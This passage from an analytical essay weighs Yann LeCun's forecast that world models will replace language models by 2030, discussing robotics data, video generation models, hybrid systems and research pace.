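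LeCun attributes the lack of domestic robots to the lack of a world model, but scarce robot data, clumsy and expensive hands, and the poor sense of touch in most robots could also explain it. If data is the main obstacle, a vision-language-action model (VLA) with enough practice could learn housework without planning. Robots' current weakness is consistent with either explanation, so it can't by itself show that LeCun's is right.

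Generative video models challenge LeCun's narrower claim that world models should not generate images. In 2025 he called predicting video "a completely intractable task". Predicting every pixel of what will really happen is intractable, but a model that generates one plausible future at a time can already test a car's driving, and Dreamer 4 learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside such a model. If robots become competent this way, LeCun will have been right that they needed world models but wrong about generating images. The one clear advantage of JEPA planners is that they plan much faster than video generators.

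### If language models and world models share the work

LeCun expects to keep language models in some form. At Davos he compared them to Broca's area, a small region of the brain that handles language, and placed thinking in the frontal cortex. Such an agent would use a language model to turn "make me some tea" into a cost function and a world model to plan how to do it. If the leading systems in January 2030 work this way, his forecast will have come true even though they contain language models.

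Most hybrids that exist in 2026 divide the work the other way round. In SayCan and RACAS, for example, a language model largely decides what to do next. A JEPA planner needs only a subgoal to aim for, so it could easily replace the part that moves the arm. The robot would then have the world model that LeCun wants, but the language model would still be the central component, because it would choose the goals and decide when the job was finished.

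A language model can also serve as a world model. The Meta system that plans in written steps uses one this way, and the Qwen team trained one to simulate software and phone screens. Such systems meet LeCun's main requirement, predicting the consequences of actions, but they do so in words. Their success would contradict his forecast that world models will replace language models, while supporting his view that agents need to predict what their actions will do.

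The strongest argument for LeCun's view is that language models' gains in 2025 and 2026 came in tasks where computers can practise cheaply and check their own answers. Robots have neither advantage. If every mistake a robot makes can break something, learning from video and planning before acting become far more valuable, and a model that did both well might later take over office work too. METR's measurements do not rule this out.

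Language-model developers can keep improving their systems while LeCun builds his, which counts against his forecast. They have far more money, their models already take images as input, and they can adopt a JEPA as a component if it proves useful. Their lead in practical use also grows every month. World models therefore seem more likely to join language models by January 2030 than to replace them.

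Faster research makes any forecast date less certain, including LeCun's deadline for replacing language models. If language models have doubled the pace of AI research at a leading laboratory, they can also speed up work on their own successors. That would make his deadline easier to meet than it looked in 2025.
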